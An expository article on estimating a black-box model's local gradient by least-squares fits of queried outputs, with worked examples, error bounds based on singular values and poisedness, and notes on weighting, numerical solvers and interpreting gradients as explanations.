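# Estimating a black-box model's local gradient by least squares: the method, its error bounds and its reliability as an explanation

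## What a local gradient says about a model, and how queries reveal it

The local gradient of a model is the list of rates at which its output changes as each input variable changes slightly from a given starting point. Anyone who knows the model's formula can calculate these rates directly. With many models, users cannot see the parameters or internal gradients and can only query the model, which means choosing an input and receiving the output. They can still estimate the gradient of such a black-box model by querying it at the input of interest (the centre point) and at several points nearby, then using least squares to fit a linear or quadratic function to the differences in output.

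Credit scoring is a typical setting. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to understand which personal data went into the assessment and how they were used. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but the court said it could be appropriate to explain how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. A gradient provides part of that explanation because it gives the rate at which the score changes with income or debt near the customer's actual figures. Whether a refusal would become an acceptance also depends on how far the score is from the threshold and whether the rate stays the same over that distance.

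### Reading a gradient

Take an invented credit model with two inputs, yearly income u and outstanding debt v, both in thousands of euros. It computes

z = −1 + 0.05u − 0.3v + 0.004uv

and converts z into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An applicant who earns 30 and owes 5 gets z = −0.4 and p of about 0.40.

The partial derivative of z with respect to income is the slope of z when only income varies. It equals 0.05 + 0.004v, which is 0.07 for this applicant. The partial derivative with respect to debt is −0.3 + 0.004u, or −0.18 for this applicant. The gradient ∇z is the vector of these two derivatives, here (0.07, −0.18). Near this applicant, an extra thousand euros of income raises z by 0.07, and an extra thousand euros of debt lowers it by about 0.18.

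Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed this reading as a general way to explain individual predictions by a classifier. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that input raises or lowers the predicted probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly. They tested it on a model that predicts whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Across a test set of 4,512 compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had mostly positive gradients. For one of these, the epoxide group, almost all the gradients in steroids were slightly negative. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the epoxide effect, but a single importance score for the whole data set would have hidden this exception. Baehrens and colleagues also warn that a gradient explains the model, which may not have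 captured the true situation.

Inputs seldom change one at a time. An offset s is the vector from the centre point to another point. The directional derivative is the rate of change along s per unit of distance, and it equals the dot product ∇f·s divided by the length of s. It is largest when s points in the direction of the gradient. If the applicant earns a thousand more and borrows a thousand more, s is (1, 1) and the dot product is 0.07 − 0.18 = −0.11. Dividing by the length √2 gives a directional derivative of about −0.078.

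The formula for z gives a fall of 0.106 for that change, not 0.110. The 0.004 difference comes from the uv term. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which records such effects. Its diagonal entries describe how the slope for each input changes as that input grows, and its off-diagonal entries describe interactions between inputs. Here the diagonal is zero and the interaction entry is 0.004, so each extra thousand of debt raises the sensitivity to income by 0.004.

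The Hessian can be informative where the gradient is zero. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of data in a row, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The Hessian still identifies the axis along which the clusters lie, but not whether to move left or right along it. Where the output is completely flat, neither the gradient nor the Hessian is informative.

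### Finite differences and Taylor's theorem

With a single input, the obvious way to estimate a slope from queries is to take a small step Δ and divide the change in output by it. This is the forward difference:

(f(x + Δ) − f(x)) / Δ

The central difference steps both ways:

(f(x + Δ) − f(x − Δ)) / 2Δ

For the applicant above, with debt fixed at 5, the true slope of the repayment probability is 1.682 percentage points per thousand euros of income. The two formulas give:

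| Step Δ (thousand euros) | Forward difference | Central difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.718 | 1.672 |
| 1 | 1.693 | 1.681 |

Cutting the step to a quarter cuts the forward error to roughly a third here, and this ratio approaches a quarter as the steps get smaller. The central error falls by a factor of 16, because curvature bends the graph by the same amount on either side of the centre point and so cancels in the subtraction. For n inputs, forward differences need n + 1 queries, one for a step along each input and one for the centre point, while central differences need 2n.

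Taylor's theorem explains these errors and extends the idea to steps in any direction. Folland, in *Higher-Order Derivatives and Taylor’s Formula in Several Variables*, obtains it by following f along the straight line from x to x + s and applying the one-variable theorem there. To second order,

f(x + s) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + ½ sᵀH(x)s + R(s)

where R(s) is the Taylor remainder, the part of the change that the polynomial leaves out. If the polynomial stops at the gradient term, the curvature term joins the remainder.

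How large the remainder can grow depends on how quickly the derivatives themselves change. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, use two constants for this. The gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving a distance r never changes it by more than Lr, and the Hessian is M-Lipschitz if the same move never changes it by more than Mr. The constant L therefore limits curvature, and M limits how fast curvature varies. With them,

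|f(x + s) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·s| ≤ (L/2)‖s‖²

|f(x + s) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·s − ½ sᵀH(x)s| ≤ (M/6)‖s‖³

where ‖s‖ is the ordinary length of s. The lecture notes *Finite-Difference Derivative Approximations* derive the inequality with L, and Belward, Turner and Oqielat (2009), in *Numerical investigations of linear least squares methods for derivative estimation*, prove the one with M for two inputs. In the credit example z has L = 0.004 and M = 0. For the offset (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, the first limit is 0.004, exactly the discrepancy found above. Someone querying a real black-box model does not know L or M and has to assume or estimate them.

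### Least squares, the pseudoinverse and singular values

Nothing obliges the queries to lie along the input axes. Coope and Tappenden (2017), in *Efficient Calculation of Regular Simplex Gradients*, start from Taylor's formula and drop everything after the gradient term. Each query at an offset sᵢ then supplies one linear equation for the unknown gradient g:

sᵢ·g = f(x + sᵢ) − f(x)

If the m offsets are the rows of a design matrix S and the m output differences form a vector d, the system is Sg = d. When there are more queries than inputs, usually no g satisfies every equation. The least-squares estimate is the g that minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies between Sg and d.

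Suppose a model has one input, and steps of 1 and 2 change its output by 1 and 3. The first query fits a slope of 1 and the second fits a slope of 1.5, so no single slope fits both. The two output changes can be plotted together as one point, (1, 3), in a plane. The pairs of changes that a single slope could produce all lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The least-squares fit is the point where a perpendicular from (1, 3) meets that line. This point is (1.4, 2.8), so the estimated slope is 1.4. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, and the fit is still the point where the perpendicular meets it.

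The pseudoinverse of S, written S⁺, performs this projection and gives the coefficients, so g = S⁺d. In the example, S⁺ is the row (1/5, 2/5), and g = 1/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.4. When there are fewer queries than inputs, many gradients fit perfectly, and the pseudoinverse returns the shortest. It therefore gives an estimate for a sample of any size, a property that *Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* (2020) uses. The estimate may still be poor, and singular values help show when it is.

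Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, explains singular values by watching what a two-by-two matrix does to a circle of radius 1. The circle becomes an ellipse. The longest and shortest distances from its centre to its edge are the two singular values, the greatest and least factors by which the matrix stretches any vector. Suppose two queries move the applicant's income and debt by (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so that

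S =

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

This matrix stretches vectors along (1, 1) by 1.9 and vectors along (1, −1) by only 0.1. The ellipse is long and thin because both queries raise income and debt by similar amounts, which barely separates the two effects. If z were exactly linear with gradient (0.07, −0.18), the queries would return changes of −0.092 and −0.117. If the second change were measured as −0.107 instead, the solution would move to about (0.023, −0.127). An error of 0.01 in one output thus causes an error of 0.07 in the gradient, because solving the equations means dividing by 0.1 along (1, −1). Offsets of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have both singular values equal to 1 and would have left the error at 0.01.

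The smallest singular value, σ_min, measures how well the queries cover the direction they cover least. If both offsets lay on one line, σ_min would be zero, the ellipse would collapse to a segment, and the queries would give no information about the slope perpendicular to that line.

### Which output to differentiate

The credit model has two natural outputs, the probability p and the quantity z, which is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). By the chain rule their gradients differ by a factor:

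∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The value at 0.5 explains the rule of thumb in the blog post *hierarchical logistic regression is easy in stan* (2015) that, near even odds, dividing a logistic regression coefficient by 4 gives the approximate effect on the probability. An applicant with p = 0.999 and the same ∇z as before would gain 0.007 percentage points per extra thousand of income, compared with 1.7 points for the applicant at 0.40. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the same flattening over larger distances. Once confidence passes about 0.99, an input ten times as far from the decision boundary gets practically the same score.

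At any one centre point, the gradients of the probability and the log-odds differ only by the positive factor p(1 − p), so they agree on the signs and ranking of the inputs. Comparisons of sensitivity between applicants can differ, however, because this factor changes with p. Measurement can also fail if an interface rounds the probability to two decimals. Every query near an applicant whose probability is very close to 1 then returns 1.00, and the estimated gradient is zero.

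One line of arithmetic converts a reported probability to log-odds, but probabilities do not determine the raw logits, the numbers that a classifier with several classes computes just before its probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates each class's logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. Two models that return identical probabilities can therefore have very different logit gradients, and no number of queries for probabilities would distinguish them. The log-odds of a class do not have this ambiguity because they depend only on its probability.

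Researchers with access to logits disagree about whether to use them or probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the choice debated and notes that most methods of its kind use pre-softmax scores. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. A least-squares fit around a single confident prediction is also prone to vanishing gradients, so log-odds are the better default there, provided the interface reports enough digits. If the question is how much the probability itself would move, the tiny gradient of p is the right answer.

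Converting probabilities to log-odds does not guarantee a useful gradient either. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), on tracing a language model's answers back to its training documents, notes that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays away from zero at high confidence, but the gradient with respect to the model's parameters can still approach zero. Logits can also level off by themselves, and a sizeable gradient at a confident prediction can then mostly reflect local fluctuations. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded 2,500 photographs in from a blank image and followed the logit of the correct class. In the image classifier Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise, on average, within the first 28% of the path. Its gradient stayed well above zero on the flat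 stretch that followed, but input rankings from that stretch did worse when the researchers tested them by deleting pixels, scoring 0.157 against 0.284 for rankings from the rising part.

### Putting the inputs on one scale

In the credit example, debt looks more than twice as influential as income, at 0.18 per thousand euros against 0.07. If income were measured in single euros, its entry would drop to 0.00007, though the model would be the same. An input such as years at the current address has no unit in common with debt and income, so comparing its entry with theirs is meaningless.

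The usual remedy is to multiply each sensitivity by a typical variation in that input. Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 12 thousand euros and their debts have a standard deviation of 2 thousand. The entries become 0.84 for income and −0.36 for debt, so income now ranks above debt in magnitude. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, recommends two standard deviations as the unit, which makes coefficients for numeric inputs comparable with those for yes-or-no inputs.

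Any such scaling depends on the population as well as the model. Among applicants with nearly equal incomes, the same model at the same centre point would rank debt first. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* cautions against treating standardised numbers as a final measure of importance. A common scale is still necessary, both before and after the queries. The radius Δ of a sample, the length of its longest offset, means little if one unit of distance is a euro along one axis and a year along another.

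### Where the method comes from

Surface fitting is one source of the least-squares method. Belward and colleagues worked with leaves that laser and sonic scanners had recorded as scattered points. To simulate droplets running across a leaf, they needed a smooth surface, which required gradients at points where they had only heights. They estimated those gradients by least squares from neighbouring points.

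Derivative-free optimisation searches for the minimum of a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. It uses the same gradient estimates as search directions and in stopping rules. Practitioners often call these estimates simplex gradients, after the simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional counterpart) that n + 1 sample points form. One advantage of freely placed points over finite differences along the axes, Berahas and colleagues note, is that an optimiser can reuse earlier evaluations.

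Researchers later applied the idea to model explanation. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the predicted probability where they could. When a classifier gave only labels, they trained a smooth approximation on those labels and differentiated that instead. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate to a model's outputs near one input, made weighted least squares common in model explanation.

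## Fitting a linear function to nearby samples

Surface fitting, derivative-free optimisation and model explanation all use the same short calculation. For a model f with n inputs and a centre point x, it has five steps:

1. Put the inputs on one scale and choose m offsets s₁, …, sₘ.
2. Query the model at x and at every x + sᵢ, which takes m + 1 queries.
3. Subtract the centre output from the others: dᵢ = f(x + sᵢ) − f(x).
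4. Stack the offsets as the rows of the design matrix S and the differences as the vector d, so that the unknown gradient g should satisfy Sg ≈ d.
5. Compute g = S⁺d.

*Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions* (Marchetti and Bonvin, 2025) suggests using each input's range for the scaling in step 1. An input u that runs from a to b becomes (u − a)/(b − a). Dividing u's entry in the fitted gradient by b − a then restores the original unit.

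### A worked example

Let f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y, with the centre point at (1, 1). The partial derivatives are 2x + 3y and 3x + 2, so the true gradient there is (5, 5). The centre output is 6, and three nearby queries give:

| Offset | Query point | Output | Difference from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (1.1, 1) | 6.51 | 0.51 |
| (0, 0.1) | (1, 1.1) | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 7.04 | 1.04 |

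Writing g = (a, b), the three equations are

0.1a = 0.51

0.1b = 0.50

0.1a + 0.1b = 1.04

The first two require a = 5.1 and b = 5.0, but then the left side of the third is 1.01 instead of 1.04. Least squares looks for the compromise that minimizes

(0.1a − 0.51)² + (0.1b − 0.50)² + (0.1a + 0.1b − 1.04)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations, known as the normal equations. In matrix form they are SᵀSg = Sᵀd, and here they read

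0.02a + 0.01b = 0.155

0.01a + 0.02b = 0.154

For instance, 0.155 is 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.04. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 0.03a = 0.156, so a = 5.2, and the first equation gives b = 5.1. The least-squares gradient is therefore (5.2, 5.1). It predicts changes of 0.52, 0.51 and 1.03, each of which differs from the observed change by 0.01.

The pseudoinverse gives the same answer in one step. For these offsets, S⁺ is 10/3 times the matrix with rows (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), so

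a = (10/3)(2 × 0.51 − 0.50 + 1.04) = 5.2

b = (10/3)(−0.51 + 2 × 0.50 + 1.04) = 5.1

These coefficients depend only on the offsets, so anyone who uses the same offsets at many centre points can compute S⁺ once and reuse it.

A linear function with gradient (5, 5) would have produced differences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The observed differences exceed these by 0.01, 0 and 0.04 because f is curved. Multiplying these excesses by S⁺ gives the error of the estimate, (0.2, 0.1), which the next section bounds.

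### How the number of samples changes the fit

When m = n and the offsets point in independent directions, S is square and S⁺ is the ordinary inverse. The fitted linear function then passes exactly through all n + 1 outputs. The simplest case is forward differences, where each offset has length Δ and lies along a different input axis. S is then Δ times the identity matrix, so each gradient entry is one output difference divided by Δ. In the example, the first two offsets alone give a gradient estimate of (5.1, 5.0).

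*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) compares a general set of n offsets with forward differences. Both use the same number of queries, but general offsets also require solving a linear system, which takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations, and their error bound is usually worse. General offsets are worth using when the user can reuse earlier queries and choose only the missing offsets so that S stays well away from singular.

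When m is greater than n and the offsets cover every direction, S⁺ equals (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ. *Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* notes that S⁺ is then a left inverse of S, meaning that S⁺S is the identity. If the model is linear and its outputs are exact, d equals S∇f and the fit returns ∇f for any such set of offsets. Different such sets give different answers only because of curvature or noise.

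The same formula, g = S⁺d, also handles samples with m below n. Its result, for any m, is the generalised simplex gradient.

Extra samples do not always improve accuracy. In the example, two offsets gave an error of length 0.10, and adding the third raised it to 0.22. The third offset is longer than the others and also picks up the interaction between x and y. Solving the equations two at a time makes its effect visible:

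| Offsets used | Gradient |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | (5.1, 5.0) |
| (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) | (5.1, 5.3) |
| (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) | (5.4, 5.0) |

The least-squares gradient (5.2, 5.1) is the plain average of these three because each pair of offsets spans a parallelogram of the same area. In general, each pair's gradient is weighted by the square of that area, so pairs of nearly parallel offsets contribute little. The third query also makes it possible to detect curvature here. A linear function fits two offsets exactly even if the model is curved, but with three, the misses of 0.01 show that the outputs do not lie on a plane.

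### Fitting through the centre point or with a free intercept

Subtracting f(x) in step 3 makes the fitted function equal the model's output at the centre point. Ordinary linear regression instead fits c + g·s to all m + 1 outputs and leaves the intercept c free. As *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) describes the difference, regression measures offsets and outputs from their averages, while the simplex gradient measures them from a chosen reference point.

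The four points of the example form a square, so the regression is easy to do by hand. The outputs average 6.775 where x = 1.1 and 6.25 where x = 1, so the slope in x is 0.525/0.1 = 5.25. The averages for y = 1.1 and y = 1 are 6.77 and 6.255, so the slope in y is 5.15. The fitted intercept is 5.9925, slightly below the true centre output of 6.

The regression gradient (5.25, 5.15) is further from (5, 5) than the gradient from the fit through the centre point, but it equals the true gradient at (1.05, 1.05), the middle of the square. This equality holds for any quadratic function when the sample is symmetric about its middle. A free intercept therefore tends to shift the estimate from the gradient at the centre point towards the gradient at the middle of the sample.

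The two fits coincide when m = n, because a single linear function passes through all the outputs. Marchetti and Bonvin note that any sample point can then serve as the reference. With more samples, the least-squares gradient depends on the reference. For example, measuring the same four outputs from (1.1, 1.1) instead of (1, 1) changes the gradient to (5.3, 5.2).

If the model is strongly curved, the two fits can have slopes of opposite sign. Suppose a model with one input returns 10 at the centre point, 7 one step away and 11 two steps away. The fit through the centre point has slope (1 × (−3) + 2 × 1)/5 = −0.2, while the regression line has slope +0.5. Neither line describes the function well, because the function falls by 3 and then rises by 4.

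The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose offsets that sum to zero, for example by pairing each with its opposite. The mean of the sample points is then the centre point, and both fits return the same gradient. The centre output also has no effect on the gradient, because multiplying by Sᵀ cancels any constant added to all the differences.

If the available points lie mostly to one side and the outputs are accurate, the fit through the centre point is the better default because it matches the known output at the point where the gradient is wanted. This argument is weaker when the outputs are noisy, since an error in f(x) enters all m differences, whereas regression with a free constant treats f(x) as one of m + 1 uncertain outputs. *Model Construction for Convex-Constrained Derivative-Free Optimization* (2024), which extends interpolation theory to regression models with a free constant,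 gives noisy functions as one reason for using them.

### Weighting the samples

Plain least squares penalizes an error of 0.01 in a predicted change equally at every distance. Multiplying equation i by a weight wᵢ before solving changes this, because the fit then minimizes the sum of wᵢ²(sᵢ·g − dᵢ)². The weights matter only when the equations conflict, so they have no effect when m = n, where the fit satisfies every equation exactly.

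Belward and colleagues divide each equation by the length of its offset. The rows of the matrix become unit vectors, and the right-hand side becomes a list of difference quotients, each an estimated slope in one direction. In the example the lengths are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1√2, so the equations become

a = 5.1

b = 5.0

(a + b)/√2 = 7.354

The normal equations are now 1.5a + 0.5b = 10.3 and 0.5a + 1.5b = 10.2, and their solution is (5.175, 5.075). Dividing by the squared length instead reduces the influence of the diagonal query further:

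| Fit | Estimated gradient | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Free intercept, unweighted | (5.25, 5.15) | 0.29 |
| Through the centre point, unweighted | (5.2, 5.1) | 0.22 |
| Divided by distance | (5.175, 5.075) | 0.19 |
| Divided by squared distance | (5.15, 5.05) | 0.16 |

*A critical analysis of some popular methods for the discretisation* (2016), a study of gradient formulas for fluid-flow simulation, explains the pattern by rewriting what each fit minimizes. The weight is 1/rᵠ, where r is the length of the offset. With q = 0, each discrepancy between a fitted slope and a difference quotient counts in proportion to the sample's distance, so the farthest points have the most influence. With q = 1, all directions count equally, and with q = 2, the nearest points dominate. There is good reason to favour near points, since a curved function departs more from its tangent plane at greater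 distances.

The exponent q = 3/2 has a special property when samples lie in opposite directions at unequal distances. Take an output that changes by s + s² over an offset s, so that the true slope at the centre point is 1. Offsets of −1 and 2 give differences of 0 and 6, and the fitted slope depends on q as follows:

| q | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 3/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |

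With q = 3/2, the curvature terms from the two sides cancel exactly, whatever the neighbours' distances. In one-dimensional tests, *A critical analysis* estimated the derivative of the hyperbolic tangent at 101 points from unevenly spaced neighbours. The unweighted fit was always the least accurate, exponents between 1 and 2 were the most accurate, and raising q to 3 brought no further improvement. When the neighbours were symmetric, all the weightings gave the same estimate. Inverse-distance weights are still used, for instance in *An energy-stable and accuracy-preserving finite volume scheme for wall-distance computations* (2026).

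Distance weights do not correct for clustering. *A unification of least-squares and Green-Gauss gradients* (2021) warns that clustered points over-represent their direction. Ten copies of the diagonal query in the unweighted example would move the estimate from (5.2, 5.1) to about (5.24, 5.14). Spreading the offsets evenly can prevent this, but anyone reusing old queries may have to drop some of the clustered ones.

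The argument for favouring near points also holds only if the outputs are accurate. Dividing an equation by its distance divides the error in its output difference by the same number, so the difference quotients from the nearest queries have the largest errors. If noise is the main source of error and is equally large everywhere, the unweighted fit is safer.

### Solving the equations on a computer

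The normal equations are convenient for hand calculation, but numerical analysts usually advise against them. Ipsen (2025), in *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations*, names QR factorisation and singular value decomposition, which both work directly on S, as the preferred methods.

QR factorisation writes S as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is upper triangular, meaning that it has only zeros below its diagonal. The least-squares problem then reduces to Rg = Qᵀd. In the example, the first column of Q is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which is the first column of S scaled to length 1. Removing from the second column of S its component along that vector, and rescaling the rest, gives (−1, 2, 1)/√6. The triangular system is

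0.1414a + 0.0707b = 1.0960

0.1225b = 0.6246

The last equation gives b = 5.1, and substituting this into the first gives a = 5.2. *Numerical Linear Algebra* (2024) notes that R is singular if the offsets do not cover every direction. The substitution would then require dividing by zero.

Singular value decomposition handles that case too. It splits the gradient into components along perpendicular directions and computes each component from the differences, dividing by the singular value for that direction. In the example, S scales vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 0.1732 and vectors along (1, −1) by a factor of 0.1. The first direction contributes (5.15, 5.15) to the gradient and the second contributes (0.05, −0.05), for a total of (5.2, 5.1). When a singular value is zero, leaving out its direction gives the shortest solution. According to the review by Berahas and colleagues, the simplex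 gradient first appeared in this form, computed from the scaled design matrix S/Δ.

The objection to the normal equations is that forming SᵀS squares the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. This happens because the singular values of SᵀS are the squares of those of S. In the example, the condition number rises from 1.73 to 3, which is harmless. For the two nearly parallel credit queries in the previous section, it rises from 19 to 361. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that solving the normal equations produces a relative error of roughly the squared condition number times the unit roundoff, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision. If S has a condition number of 10⁷, the error is around 1%. Beyond that point, Ipsen considers the normal equations numerically singular.

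*Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* (2022) gives an example of how forming SᵀS can lose information. Suppose the rows of S are (1, 1) and (e, 0), where e is a billionth. The computer can store e, but it rounds the top-left entry of SᵀS, 1 + e², to 1 because e² is too small relative to 1. All four entries of the computed SᵀS are then 1, so it is singular even though S is not.

The effect also appears in practice. *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* (2026) compared the normal equations with direct least squares when fitting ever wider networks to a known function. Beyond a certain width, the error from the normal equations stopped falling, while the error from direct least squares kept falling.

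Even with QR, the error can depend on the square of the condition number. Ipsen's bound for small changes to the matrix includes this square, multiplied by the size of the residual relative to the fit. If the sample points barely vary in some direction and a plane fits them badly, the estimated gradient is therefore sensitive to such changes with any solver. Ipsen also shows that a suitable change of variables, called preconditioning, can make the normal equations almost as accurate as QR. For a matrix with 6,000 rows and 1,000 columns, preconditioning reduced the condition number from 10⁸ to about 4.2.

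For a linear fit with a handful of well-spread offsets, any of these solvers will do. The choice matters more when the offsets nearly line up or when the matrix also has columns for curvature, whose entries shrink with Δ². Even then, a better solver removes only the rounding error, not the error from curvature or from noise in the outputs. Printing the singular values from a separate decomposition also helps. *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* cautions that a standard least-squares routine tends to discard small singular values and can make a matrix look better conditioned than it is. The routine then returns a gradient with almost no component in the discarded direction, which a user could mistake for evidence that the model is insensitive to that direction.

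## The error bound: Taylor remainder divided by the smallest singular value

Even an exact solution of the least-squares equations differs from the true gradient when the model is curved. In the worked example this truncation error was (0.2, 0.1), but calculating it required the true gradient, which a user querying a real black-box model doesn't know. The user can still bound the error using a bound on the model's curvature and a measure of how well the offsets cover the direction they cover least.

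### Deriving the bound

Suppose that the outputs are exact and that the model has a gradient ∇f at the centre point. Let rᵢ be the Taylor remainder at sample i:

rᵢ = f(x + sᵢ) − f(x) − ∇f·sᵢ

Stacking the m remainders as a vector r gives

d = S∇f + r

This only rearranges the definition, so it holds for any offsets. Multiplying both sides by the pseudoinverse gives the least-squares estimate:

g = S⁺d = S⁺S∇f + S⁺r

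The next step needs offsets that cover every direction, which requires m ≥ n. S⁺S is then the identity matrix, and

g − ∇f = S⁺r

The error is therefore a weighted sum of the remainders, with weights that depend only on the offsets. Since S⁺ divides by the singular values of S, it stretches no vector by more than 1/σ_min(S), and

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / σ_min(S)

To limit the model's curvature, we assume that its gradient is L-Lipschitz along the straight lines from the centre point to the samples. Each remainder is then at most L‖sᵢ‖²/2 in size, which is at most LΔ²/2 because no offset is longer than Δ. The vector of m remainders therefore has length at most √m·LΔ²/2.

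The last step separates the size of the sample from its shape. The scaled design matrix Ŝ = S/Δ has smallest singular value σ_min(S)/Δ, so

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ √m·LΔ / (2σ_min(Ŝ))

Halving every offset leaves Ŝ unchanged and halves the bound. The factor √m/σ_min(Ŝ) depends only on the shape of the sample, so a user can calculate it before querying the model and compare designs without knowing L.

If the model has a kink or a jump between the centre point and a sample, no finite L exists there, so the last inequality does not apply. The earlier inequality, which uses ‖r‖, still holds as long as the gradient exists at the centre point.

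*Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* dates the first bound of this kind, with an error proportional to Δ, to the late 1990s. It also uses S⁺S = I to extend a related bound for centred differences from m = n to larger samples. Marchetti and Bonvin call the m = n result the delta bound and describe it as the established bound in derivative-free optimisation. Chen, Hare and Roberts (2026) prove in *Accuracy and Relationships of Quadratic Models in Derivative-free Optimization* that bounds of the same order hold for several kinds of quadratic model, which also fit curvature.

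### The bound in the worked example

For f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y at (1, 1), the offsets (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) left remainders of 0.01, 0 and 0.04. The length of r is √0.0017, or about 0.041, and σ_min(S) is 0.1. The first inequality therefore limits the length of the error to 0.41, and its actual length is 0.22.

The second inequality needs L. The Hessian of f is the same everywhere:

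| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 3 |
| y | 3 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 + √10 and 1 − √10, and L is the larger of their absolute values, about 4.16. The longest offset has length Δ = 0.141, and σ_min(Ŝ) = 0.1/0.141 = 0.707. The bound is

√3 × 4.16 × 0.141 / (2 × 0.707) = 0.72

Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.41 comes from the component of r that no linear function can reproduce. Least squares leaves this component in the residuals, so it does not affect the estimated gradient. The rest of the gap arises because the bound divides all of r by 0.1, the singular value for the direction (1, −1), although most of the remainder acts along (1, 1), where the singular value is 0.173.

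The further gap between 0.41 and 0.72 comes from replacing the actual remainders with their upper bounds. For example, the remainder at the second offset is zero because f is linear in y when x is fixed, but the bound uses 0.042.

### Offsets that nearly line up

If the offsets are instead (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.01) and (0.1, 0.02), they all point in almost the same direction, and the remainders are 0.010, 0.013 and 0.016.

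| | Spread offsets | Nearly collinear offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Length of r | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| σ_min(S) | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Actual error | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| ‖r‖/σ_min(S) | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| Bound from L | 0.72 | 2.66 |

The remainders are smaller in total than before, but σ_min has fallen to a seventh of its earlier value. The estimated gradient is (5.1, 5.3) instead of (5, 5). The error in the second entry is easy to trace, since for these offsets

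error in the y-slope = (r₃ − r₁)/0.02 = 0.006/0.02 = 0.3

A linear function with gradient (5.1, 5.3) exactly reproduces the three output differences of 0.510, 0.563 and 0.616. The residuals are zero, yet the estimate is worse than the one from the spread offsets, which missed each difference by 0.01. Small residuals therefore do not show that a gradient estimate is accurate. Here the three samples lie on a line along which f is linear, so its curvature does not show up in the residuals.

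### Poisedness and Λ-poisedness

Researchers in derivative-free optimisation call a sample "poised" if it determines a fit. With m = n, a sample is poised for a linear fit if S is invertible. This yes-or-no property is too weak, because any two of the nearly collinear offsets determine a gradient, but a small disturbance changes that gradient greatly.

Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente (2003), in *Error Estimates and Poisedness in Multivariate Polynomial Interpolation*, introduced a graded version. A sample is Λ-poised in the ball of radius Δ around the centre point if every offset v in that ball is a combination of the sampled offsets,

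v = λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ

with weights whose vector (λ₁, …, λₙ) has length at most Λ. They prove that this holds exactly when the inverse of S stretches no vector by more than Λ/Δ. In terms of singular values, the condition is

σ_min(Ŝ) ≥ 1/Λ

The smallest possible Λ is therefore 1/σ_min(Ŝ), and when m = n the error bound becomes √n·ΛLΔ/2. *Geometry of Sample Sets in Derivative Free Optimization. Part II* (2005) extends the idea to samples with more or fewer points than the fit has unknowns.

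Λ is about 7.2 for the nearly collinear offsets but only 1.4 for the spread offsets. Reaching the point (0, 0.102), at distance Δ from the centre in the y direction, requires combining the nearly collinear offsets with weights of −5.1, 0 and 5.1. The weights are large because the first and third offsets almost cancel, and estimating the slope in y magnifies their remainders in the same way.

Conn and colleagues also describe the condition geometrically. The centre point and the samples must form a simplex "fat" enough that flattening it would require moving at least one point by a distance proportional to Δ/Λ. With the nearly collinear offsets, moving the first up by 0.01 and the third down by 0.01 puts all three at (0.1, 0.01). The root sum of squares of these two moves is √2 × 0.01, almost exactly σ_min(S).

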